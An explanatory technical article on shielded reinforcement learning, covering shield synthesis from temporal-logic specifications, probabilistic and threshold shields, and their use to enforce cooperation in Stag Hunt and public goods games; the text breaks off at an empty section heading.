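# Shielded reinforcement learning for cooperation: how constraints on actions are defined, enforced and paid for

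## What is a shield, and what problem of cooperation is it meant to solve?

Shielded reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error while a separate component, the shield, keeps their behaviour within a written rule. The shield sits between an agent and its environment. If the agent's next move would break the rule, the shield blocks the move, replaces it or makes it less likely, both during and after training. Engineers build the shield from a formal statement of the rule, called the specification.

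Shields were first developed to keep machines from causing accidents. More recently, researchers have tried using them to get agents with separate interests to cooperate. Chatterji and Acar (2024) provided most of the direct evidence on this use in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained pairs of agents on small games from game theory.

### Learning alone and learning in company

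In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (one of them the starting state), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

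The agent's policy is the rule by which it assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a | s). What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

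The agent isn't given the transition probabilities, so it has to learn which actions are rewarded by trying them, including bad ones. This was the original argument for a shield, because a penalty in the reward teaches an agent to avoid crashes only after it has crashed a few times. What the agent learns about an action also holds only as long as the environment keeps responding in the same way.

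The usual proofs that a learning algorithm settles on an optimal policy assume that the environment stays fixed, so they do not carry over to several agents learning at once. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies change while it is still learning about them. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Suppose that an action earns a high reward only if a partner does its share. An agent that tries the action early, while its partner still acts at random, will record a low average reward. A thousand rounds later, the same action in the same state may earn much more, or even less. Chatterji and Acar's baseline agents are nonetheless independent learners, meaning that each one runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other as part of the environment.

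### Two ways for cooperation to fail

This mutual adjustment can settle at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. A game can have several equilibria, some better for everybody than others, or it can have a single equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. Cooperation fails differently in these two cases, as a small game of each kind shows.

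Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, count the Stag Hunt among the simplest and most heavily studied coordination problems. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and going for something a player can get alone, which is mushrooms in Peysakhovich and Lerer's version and a hare in Chatterji and Acar's. In the version Chatterji and Acar used, one player's payoffs are as follows.

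| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 5 | −1 |
| Player hunts hare | 3 | 2 |

The 5 and the 2 are the rewards per round that Chatterji and Acar report for pairs that always hunt stag and pairs that always hunt hare. The 3 and the −1 can be calculated from another equilibrium they report, in which each player randomly hunts stag 60% of the time and averages 2.6 a round. A player has no reason to mix two actions unless both give the same average reward, so each action must average 2.6. If x is the reward for hunting stag alone, then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4x = 2.6, so x = −1. If y is the reward for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, then 0.6y + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so y = 3.

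Hunting stag together is an equilibrium here, because a player who switches to hare drops from 5 to 3. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to stag drops from 2 to −1. The problem is how to reach the better equilibrium, either from the start or after settling on the worse one. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 6p − 1 on average and hunting hare is worth p + 2, so stag is better only when p is above 0.6. Two untrained agents that choose at random start at p = 0.5, where stag averages 2 and hare 2.5. Each agent therefore learns to hunt hare a little more often, which lowers p for the other. By p = 0.4, the advantage of hare has doubled from 0.5 to 1. Both players end up with 2 a round instead of 5, although neither has made a mistake. Chatterji and Acar's unshielded agents did end up hunting hare.

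Pushing the agents past the 60% mark would be enough to reverse this, because the same adjustment would then move both of them towards hunting the stag. Steering players to one of several equilibria is called equilibrium selection.

No such push works in a public goods game. Each of n players holds an endowment and either pays it into a common pot (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The rules multiply the pot by a factor f and then divide it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing in. Player i receives

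rᵢ = (f / n) × Σⱼ cⱼ I(aⱼ) + cᵢ (1 − I(aᵢ))

where cⱼ is the endowment of player j, I(aⱼ) is 1 if player j cooperates and 0 if it defects, and the sum runs over all players. The term with f / n is the player's share of the pot, and the rest is whatever the player kept back. With two players, an endowment of 2 each and a multiplier of 1.5, one player's payoffs come to this.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
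|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Player defects | 3.5 | 2 |

If both players cooperate, each puts in 2, the pot of 4 grows to 6, and each takes 3. If only one cooperates, the pot of 2 grows to 3 and each takes 1.5. The defector also kept its own 2, so it ends with 3.5. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating. So both defect and get 2 each, although each would have had 3 if both had cooperated.

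This happens when f is between 1 and n. A player who puts c into the pot gets back c × f / n, which is less than c if f is less than n. The group as a whole gets back c × f, which is more than c if f is more than 1. A game in which each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. With two players, the public goods game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. Nobody should contribute when f is below 1, because the pot shrinks, and even a purely selfish player should contribute when f is above 2. In Chatterji and Acar's "extended" public goods game, the multiplier f varies at random from round to round. They ran the game with average multipliers between 0.5 and 5, which covers all of these cases.

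The claim that cooperation is not an equilibrium applies to a single round. Players who expect to keep meeting, with no known last round, and who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Agents may discover this arrangement by trial and error, but the payoffs of a single round do not lead them to it.

A shield does a different job in each game. In the Stag Hunt, a shield that keeps both agents off the hare could in principle be removed once they have learned to hunt the stag, because neither would then gain by going back to the hare. In the public goods game the shield would have to stay on, because it holds each agent to an action that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 a round, and an agent that is still learning will discover this once the shield is gone. Chatterji and Acar present shields as a mechanism for equilibrium selection across their whole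 set of games, including social dilemmas. That description is accurate for the Stag Hunt but overstates what a shield does in a single-round social dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. A shield that enforces cooperation there changes the game by removing one of the players' options.

### Where shields came from

The idea of a shield came from hardware verification. Engineers can prove that a circuit design has some critical property by exhaustive automatic checking (model checking), but large designs are often too complex for this. They can also generate a correct design directly from a specification (reactive synthesis), but then they have to specify everything the design should do, which can be as hard as building it. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed leaving the complicated design unproved and attaching a small component, the shield,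 that monitors its inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would violate one of a handful of critical properties. The shield is generated automatically from those properties, without regard to how the design works inside, so it can guard even a third-party part whose source code the buyer cannot inspect.

Their running example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle is approaching, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A real controller might also take in sensor readings, the time of day and the weather, and coordinate with the lights at other junctions, but the shield needs none of that to enforce the three rules. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield changes the output to, for example, green for the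 highway and red for the farm road.

A component that always showed red in both directions would also satisfy all three rules, but no car would ever move. Bloem and colleagues therefore required both correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the design and shield together always satisfy the properties. Minimum interference means that the shield alters an output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. This preserves useful behaviour that nobody thought to include in the specification.

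Methods for enforcing rules on a running program existed before 2015. Bloem and colleagues mention one by Schneider that halts the program when it breaks a rule, one by Ligatti and colleagues that suppresses or inserts actions, and one by Falcone and colleagues that holds actions back until the execution is known to be safe. None of these would work for a traffic light, which must show a signal at every moment and cannot delay it until later events are known.

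*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the shield to a learning agent instead of a hardware design. Learning algorithms, like big circuits, are often hard to analyse, and an agent's policy also keeps changing as it learns. The shield can stand before the agent and give it a list of safe actions at each step, or stand after the agent and correct the chosen action if it is unsafe. In both arrangements, the agent may follow any policy within the rules, and the rules hold from the first step of training. The safe actions are determined beforehand from the specification and a simplified model of the environment.

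These shields either allow an action or reject it. A later variant, the probabilistic logic shield of Yang, Marra and De Raedt, lowers an action's probability according to its risk. AIhub's *Safe reinforcement learning via probabilistic logic shields* (2023) stresses that this variant still defines safety by logic rather than by a number, and that it can use noisy input such as images. Chatterji and Acar applied this kind of shield to games with several agents.

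### How "safe" came to mean "complies with the rule"

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification, both during learning and execution. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". A safety specification is a rule for which every violation becomes definite at some point in the sequence and cannot be repaired by later events. Their examples are that the level in a water tank should never fall below one litre, and that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

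The definition depends on a rule's form, not its subject, so a rule need not concern harm, although the examples suggest that it must. "Never keep your endowment" has the same form as "never let the tank run low". "Cooperate sooner or later" does not, because an observer could never say at any point that a player had broken the rule for good. So even the older definition allowed rules about cooperation, though Alshiekh and colleagues did not have that use in mind.

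Chatterji and Acar define formally-constrained safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while "maximally satisfying" a set of formal specifications, during both learning and deployment. The specifications may state a social norm or an equilibrium condition, and breaking one need not harm anyone. Chatterji and Acar contrast this with earlier work on shields, which informally calls an action unsafe if it may lead to harm. In support, they cite a survey by Gu and colleagues that describes safe agents as acting in obedience to human desire. "Maximally satisfying" also allows a shield that reduces violations without ruling them out, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' definition requires the agent to satisfy the specification outright.

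In these experiments, an action is "safe" if the shield permits it, which can differ from the ordinary meaning of the word. One of the shields that Chatterji and Acar wrote for the Stag Hunt has a single rule, which classes hunting hare as unsafe. Hare would ordinarily be called the safe choice, because its payoff is never below 2, while a player who hunts stag can lose 1. Under this shield, an agent gets a perfect safety score by always hunting stag, the riskier choice. In the public goods game, the shield keeps a running estimate of the average multiplier and treats cooperating as unsafe when the estimate is below 1. This is reasonable, because the pot then loses money on average, but it means that agents can earn a high safety score by consistently declining to cooperate.

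## How does a shield work out which actions to block?

The shield that forbids hunting hare in the Stag Hunt only has to block that one action, because hunting hare is itself the violation. Most rules are harder to enforce, because an action can make a violation unavoidable long before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Once the car reaches the edge, no action can stop it going over, so the shield has to slow it down much earlier. Before training begins, their method finds every action that could leave the agent unable to keep the rule.

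### Writing the rule as a formula

Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules in a version of temporal logic called linear temporal logic (LTL). Its building blocks are propositions that hold or fail at each step, such as "the valve is open". The usual connectives (∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") combine them, and four operators refer to time:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- G p: p holds at every step from now on.
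- F p: p holds at some step, now or later.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step until then.

The formula G(r ∨ X g), for example, requires that at every step either r holds or g holds one step later. If r fails at one step and g fails at the next, the sequence has broken the rule, and no later step can undo the violation.

This makes the formula a safety property, the only kind of rule that the method covers. Any sequence that breaks a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Adding a deadline can turn other rules into safety properties. For example, "cooperate sooner or later" is not a safety property, but "cooperate at least once in the first ten rounds" is, because any violation is certain after round ten.

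### Turning the formula into a game

An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence step by step and updates its state. Its states record the information about the past needed to check the rule. For the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds, the automaton only has to count the seconds since the valve opened. If the sequence breaks the rule, the automaton enters an unsafe state.

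The shield also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. This second automaton describes the environment with a few labels, such as "the level is between 1 and 99 litres", and contains no probabilities or rewards. It can be crude, and it can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states. But it has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, because otherwise the shield may allow unsafe actions. It can also include things the real environment can't do, though the shield may then block safe actions.

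Running the two automata side by side produces a game between the system and the environment. Each position is a pair of states, one from each automaton. On each turn the environment picks the next observation, the system picks an action, and both automata move accordingly. The system loses if the specification automaton enters an unsafe state, and wins automatically if the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The real environment need not be hostile, but treating it as an opponent ensures that the shield is ready for the worst case, however unlikely.

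The winning region, W, is the set of positions from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. To find it, an algorithm starts with all the safe positions and removes any where the environment can make a move after which no action by the system leads back into the set. Each removal can make other positions fail this test, so the algorithm repeats it until all the remaining positions pass. Those positions form W.

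The shield then follows a single rule. In position g, after observation l, it permits the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ(g, l, a) is the position that results from action a. From every position in W there is at least one such action, so the shield never leaves the agent with nothing to do.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. The controller opens and closes the valve. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, it must wait at least three seconds after each switch before switching again. The agent's task is to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. With one time step per second, the rule is as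 follows.

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first line requires the water level to stay between the two limits. The second requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the third requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps.

The resulting game has 602 positions, counting all the losing outcomes as one position and all the outcomes that the abstraction excludes as another. Most are winning, and simple arithmetic is enough to find the rest. Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 litres. If the controller opens the valve, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flows out, so the level reaches 100 and breaks the rule. From 93 litres, the level reaches 99 at worst, and the controller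 can then close the valve in time. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at any level above 93.

Closing the valve stops the inflow for at least three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 litres. A tank holding 4 litres would still have at least 1 left, but one holding 3 could run empty. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level is at least 4 litres. If the valve is closed and the level has fallen to 1 litre, the shield only allows the controller to open it. The level then can't fall any further, because at least as much water flows in as flows out. The algorithm derives the numbers 93 and 4, which don't appear in the formula, from the three-second rule and the range of possible flows.

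### Shielding before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield lists the safe actions before the agent chooses one, so the agent in effect learns in a smaller Markov decision process without the forbidden actions.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent needs no information about the shield, so this also works with a policy that is no longer learning. The agent can also rank several actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

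Replacing an action raises the question of what the agent should learn from it. Suppose that the agent chooses a forbidden action, the shield carries out a safe one instead, and the environment returns a reward. The agent can credit this reward to the safe action as usual. For the forbidden action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two possibilities:

- **A punishment.** The agent records a negative reward for the forbidden action, and so learns to avoid it without ever breaking the rule. But there is no guarantee that the final policy will be free of forbidden actions.
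- **The same reward.** The agent credits the forbidden action with whatever the safe one earned. It then has no reason to avoid the forbidden action, and may well end up with a policy that chooses it.

With either method, the shield has to stay on after training. With the second, the learned policy may depend on the shield to replace its bad choices with good ones.

A designer might want to remove a Stag Hunt shield once both agents have learned to hunt the stag, but whether the better equilibrium survives without the shield depends partly on how the agents learned from its corrections. Suppose a post-posed shield replaced every choice of hare with stag, and the agents credited the reward to hare. Both actions would then appear to earn 5 a round. Agents with no preference between the two actions would each choose stag about half the time, which is below the 60% needed to make hunting stag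 worthwhile. If the designer then removed the shield, the agents would drift back to hunting hare.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar dependence in experiments with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better than unshielded ones during training in every case. In most of the experiments, however, their final policies were less safe than those of the unshielded agents, which had learned from their own crashes. Könighofer and colleagues tried to prevent this with "informed" shields, which give the agent a negative reward for each blocked action, but the result was the same.

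### What the proofs cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent, shield and environment together cannot produce a sequence of events that breaks the rule, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. They prove the second claim by showing that, for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action would risk a violation that the agent could not rule out by anything it did later. A more lenient shield would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that the designer has not excluded.

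A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, because a shield and a Markov decision process together form another Markov decision process. It settles on the best policy that the shield permits, which may get less reward than the best policy overall. With a post-posed shield, the argument also requires that when every action in the agent's ranking is unsafe, the shield chooses the replacement from a fixed probability distribution.

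These results assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, that the abstraction is correct, and that the learner can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The third assumption matters when a rule depends on the past. If a learner could see the water level but not the time since the last switch, it could not tell why the same action was permitted at one moment and forbidden at the next. A rule that concerns only the present, such as "never hunt hare", usually avoids this problem.

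An error in the abstraction is more serious because it can disable the shield. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues designed it this way because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

The correctness proof uses no probabilities, so it still holds when the environment contains other learning agents, provided that the abstraction includes every move they could make. The convergence proof does not apply in that case, because it assumes a fixed environment. Rules about what several agents do together pose another problem, because no single agent controls all the actions involved.

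### How shielded agents performed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task. In two experiments, a robot on a grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order. On a 9 by 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and the shield took 2 seconds to compute. On a 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, and the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots earned negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

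Part of this speed came from the corrections, because each time the shield replaced an action, the agent could update its estimates for at least two actions at once, or up to four if it had submitted a ranking of three. On the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three actions and received no punishment for corrections found the best route, while the others settled for a worse one. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot that received large penalties for unsafe actions failed to reach the maximum reward, although a shielded robot and an unshielded robot without those penalties both reached it. Large penalties can therefore make a learner too cautious to find the best policy, and a shield avoids the need for them.

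The other tasks were a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. The car had to drive clockwise round a block without hitting a wall, and its shield received only a signal showing which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. This prevented all violations of these rules but made no difference to the score. On the water tank, all learners found an optimal policy, but those with a shield did so in much less time.

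None of the shielded agents did worse than its unshielded counterpart, but the tasks favoured shielding. In the grid worlds, the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment, and the rule didn't require the agent to give up much reward in any of the tasks. Crashing was already bad for the agent, so the shield blocked actions that the agent had reason to avoid anyway. In a social dilemma, a shield that enforces cooperation blocks actions that would earn the agent more reward.

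### Blocking an action only when the risk is too high

The water tank shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres even if an overflow is extremely unlikely, because the abstraction contains no probabilities. Where almost every action carries some small risk, such a shield would block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, therefore used a model with probabilities and blocked only the actions whose risk passed a threshold. They calculated the risks by formal verification, on just the part of the environment that matters for safety. In experiments with Pac-Man and with service robots, they found that shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes. (Probabilistic logic shields, which make a risky action less likely without blocking it, are a different method despite the similar name.)

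Könighofer and colleagues build on this approach. For each action a, they calculate v(a), the lowest probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps if the agent takes a now and the safest available actions afterwards. If v* is the smallest of these values, the shield permits a when

δ · v(a) ≤ v*

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose that three actions carry risks of 1%, 1.5% and 10%, and that δ is 0.5. The shield then permits any action with no more than twice the lowest risk, so it permits the first two and blocks the third. At δ = 1 it would permit only the safest action, and at δ = 0 it would permit all three.

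This test compares each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always passes. A fixed limit, such as a 5% chance of a violation, could block every action in a dangerous situation. Könighofer and colleagues also allow a fixed limit, but they use the safest action when none meets it. They look only k steps ahead because over an unlimited future the probability of a violation is often 1, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore enter a situation where every action is dangerous, if the danger is more than k steps away.

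### Which thresholds give a guarantee

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. An agent makes two decisions, each between a careful action and one that ends in disaster 10% of the time, and then faces a further 10% risk that it can't avoid. If the agent is careful both times, its total risk is 10%. One risky action raises this to 19%, and two raise it to 27.1%.

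Suppose the total risk must not exceed 20%, so the agent may take either risky action but not both. At both decisions, the threshold test compares a risk of 10% for the careful action with 19% for the risky one, assuming that the agent is careful from then on. If δ is below about 0.53, the shield permits the risky action both times, and the total risk can reach 27.1%. If δ is higher, the shield blocks it both times, even for an agent that would have taken only one of the risks. No value of δ works, because whether the shield should permit the second risky action depends on whether the agent took the first.

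A shield with memory could handle this example, but memory is not always enough. Heck and colleagues look for a shield that keeps every agent's total risk within the limit and never interferes with a policy that is already within it. If the limit is zero, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield meets both requirements. But for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield can meet both.

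The proof works roughly as follows for a risk limit of 50%. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with one harmless action and one fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it in both rooms is always fatal. Suppose the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room. Whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the second room, and the shield has no information about that. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that takes the fatal action only in the first room. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action in the second room, and so it interferes with the policy that takes it only there.

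A designer therefore has to give up one of the two requirements. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far and steps in only when the sum passes the allowance. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about every situation that did not come up. It guarantees that the total risk stays within the limit, but in their tests it permitted no more than a shield with a limit of zero.

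A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It fixes in advance which risks to permit, for example the fatal action in the first room but never in the second, and permits as many as it can without exceeding the limit. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from records of the agent's choices, adding a choice only if the worst case stays within the limit. Choices can be added between episodes but not during one. If they were added during an episode, the shield would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 100%.

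They compared these shields on four simulated tasks. In one, a power management problem, an agent trained purely for reward had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state. With the limit set at 5%, a threshold shield that tests the difference between risks allowed every action and left the risk at 47.9%. A zero-risk shield allowed 77.1% of the agent's actions. A shield built from recorded choices allowed 84.8% and brought the risk down to the 5% limit. Testing the ratio of risks instead, as Könighofer and colleagues do, didn't help either, because all four tasks had a policy with no risk. This made v* zero at the start, and the test then rejects any action with any risk for every δ above 0.

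A rule like "never hunt hare" avoids these difficulties, because the limit is zero and the agent can always comply. They could arise for a more tolerant norm, such as one that lets an agent defect in at most one game in ten on average, and would make that norm harder to guarantee.

### Shields that adapt

So far, the shield's rule and its model of the environment have both stayed fixed. Some newer shields revise the model as data come in. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up this approach for probabilistic shields. Chatterji and Acar's public goods shield does something similar on a small scale. It updates its estimate of the average multiplier, which can change the action that its fixed rule requires.

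In other cases the rule itself changes. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that crosses unknown terrain and detects obstacles only when they are close. Each new obstacle adds a rule about where the robot must not go. Computing a new shield each time could take too long, and there are too many possible arrangements of obstacles to prepare a shield for each one. Even the coarsest grid they used divides the robot's surroundings into 400 cells, any of which may be blocked, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

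Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield for each cell in advance and combine the ones they need while the robot is moving. The combined shield permits only the actions that all of its component shields permit. This can create dead ends, positions where no action is permitted, such as when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm therefore blocks moves that could lead to a dead end, then moves that could lead to any new dead ends this creates, and so on. This is the same backward elimination that finds the winning region, but it runs faster because the component shields have already ruled out many moves.

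The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next, even though an obstacle may lie just out of sight. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's view as blocked. If the new shield has no safe action from the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a workable replacement is available.

Preparing the component shields took about 19 minutes on the finest grid, including the abstraction. Across 70 randomly generated navigation problems, combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. A designer could in principle use the same method to add or withdraw social norms during a game, preparing one shield for each norm instead of one for each combination. But the safety proof assumes that obstacles never move, so it wouldn't cover other players moving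 around. The robot also sometimes got stuck, even though the shield always left it a safe action.

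## How does a shield make an action less likely without blocking it?

The probabilistic shields in the previous section calculate risks, but they still either permit an action or block it. Heck and colleagues define a shield more generally, as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's action probabilities and returns new action probabilities. Blocking an action means setting its probability to zero, but the definition also allows smaller changes. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) lowers an action's probability according to how likely the action is to break the rule.

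A shield that makes an action less likely without blocking it is meant to cope with unreliable sensors. Suppose a robot's sensors indicate a 60% chance of fire in the cell above and a 40% chance in the cell to the right. A shield that can only permit or block actions has to round these to 1 and 0, so it forbids moving up and treats moving right as perfectly safe, although the robot would run into fire there 40% of the time.

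### A shield as a small program

The designer writes the shield in ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical statements. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that probably has lava on its right, which looks like this in ProbLog:

```
0.1::act(left); 0.7::act(right); 0.0::act(up); 0.2::act(down).

0.1::lava(left). 0.9::lava(right). 0.0::lava(up). 0.0::lava(down).

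unsafe :- act(D), lava(D).
safe :- \+unsafe.
```

The first line lists the action probabilities of the base policy, which is the policy the learner proposes. The semicolons mean that the agent takes exactly one of the actions. The second line lists the sensor facts, each with the probability that it is true. ProbLog treats these facts as independent. The last two lines are the rules that define the agent as unsafe if it moves in a direction D where there is lava, and safe otherwise.

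Neural networks can supply the numbers in the first two parts from a camera image, so the designer only has to write the rules. The rules can have probabilities too. In Yang and colleagues' driving example, a car that accelerates towards an obstacle crashes with probability 0.9. If the chance of an obstacle ahead is 0.8, accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.72, so its safety is 0.28. The program contains only what is relevant to the rule, so the designer doesn't need a full model of the environment. Debot and colleagues point out that a user can also add lava or change the rules without retraining the agent.

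The probability of "safe" is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of true and false facts in which "safe" holds. To avoid going through the combinations at every step, ProbLog compiles the program once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which the shield reuses in every state.

### The reweighting formula

The program gives the safety of each action, P(safe | s, a). Averaging this over the base policy π gives the policy's overall safety, or safety score:

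P_π(safe | s) = Σₐ P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s)

The shielded policy π⁺ multiplies each action's probability by its safety and divides by the overall safety, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

This is the conditional probability that the agent took action a, given that the outcome was safe. Actions safer than the policy's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. In the lava example, the overall safety is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, which gives the following result.

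| Move | Base probability | Safety | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Down | 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 |

Moving left becomes more likely despite its 10% risk, because the average move under the base policy was much riskier. Moving up is perfectly safe, but its probability stays at zero because the formula only rescales the base policy's probabilities.

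The same calculation works for a social norm. Suppose a designer softens the rule against hunting hare, so that hunting stag has a safety of 1 and hunting hare a safety of 0.1. An agent that hunts stag with probability 0.2 and hare with probability 0.8 has an overall safety of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. After reweighting, it hunts stag with probability 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.714 and hare with probability 0.286, which raises its overall safety to 0.743.

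In the version of the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting stag gives an agent a higher expected reward than hunting hare if its partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time. If an agent's base policy hunts stag more than about 13% of the time, this soft shield raises that rate above 60%. When two such agents play together, stag is therefore the better choice for each, although neither shield forbids hunting hare.

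If hunting hare had a safety of 0, the formula would remove it and the agent would always hunt stag. A hard constraint is therefore a special case of reweighting, in which every action has a safety of either 0 or 1. Chatterji and Acar call a shield deterministic when only one action has a safety above 0, because the agent then has a single choice.

### Why the safety score cannot fall

Write S for the safety of an action drawn at random from the base policy, and E for the average over that policy. The old safety score is E[S]. The new one averages S over the shielded policy:

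Σₐ π⁺(a | s) × S(a) = Σₐ π(a | s) × S(a)² / E[S] = E[S²] / E[S]

The new score is thus the mean of the squared safeties divided by their mean. Since the variance of S is E[S²] − E[S]², this equals

E[S] + Var(S) / E[S]

A variance is never negative, so the score can't fall. Yang and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, but the variance form also shows the size of the gain. In the Stag Hunt example, E[S²] = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. The variance is 0.208 − 0.28² = 0.1296, and dividing it by 0.28 gives the gain of 0.463.

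The gain is zero when the variance is zero, which happens when all the actions the policy uses are equally safe. Chatterji and Acar overlook this case when they claim that a group of shielded agents is strictly safer than the same group without shields whenever any agent's base policy violates its shield. An agent that always hunts hare under the softened rule breaks the rule 90% of the time, but the shield has only one action to reweight, so it changes nothing and the score stays at 0.1. The claim holds only if at least one agent's base policy mixes actions of different safety in some state that the agents can reach.

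The result also compares the two policies one state at a time. A shielded agent acts differently, so it reaches different states, some of which may be more dangerous. It could therefore break the rule more often than the base policy over a whole episode, even though it scores at least as high in every state.

### When the base policy never chooses a safe action

If the base policy gives zero probability to every action with a safety above 0, the overall safety is 0 and the formula divides by zero. This would happen if an agent were certain to hunt hare and a rule strictly forbade it. Chatterji and Acar's proof that deterministic shields exist has the same gap, because it divides by the base probability of the one permitted action, which can be 0.

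A strict shield can enforce an action as long as the agent gives it some probability, and a neural network usually gives every action at least a tiny probability. If the agent would hunt stag once in a thousand rounds, a strict shield makes it hunt stag in every round, while the softened rule raises the rate only to about 1%. A soft shield therefore has little effect on an agent that almost always chooses the same action, unless that action has a safety close to 0.

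A threshold shield doesn't have this weakness, because the actions it permits don't depend on the base policy. If no action meets the risk limit, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits the actions whose safety is within a fixed margin of the safest action's.

### Learning through the shield

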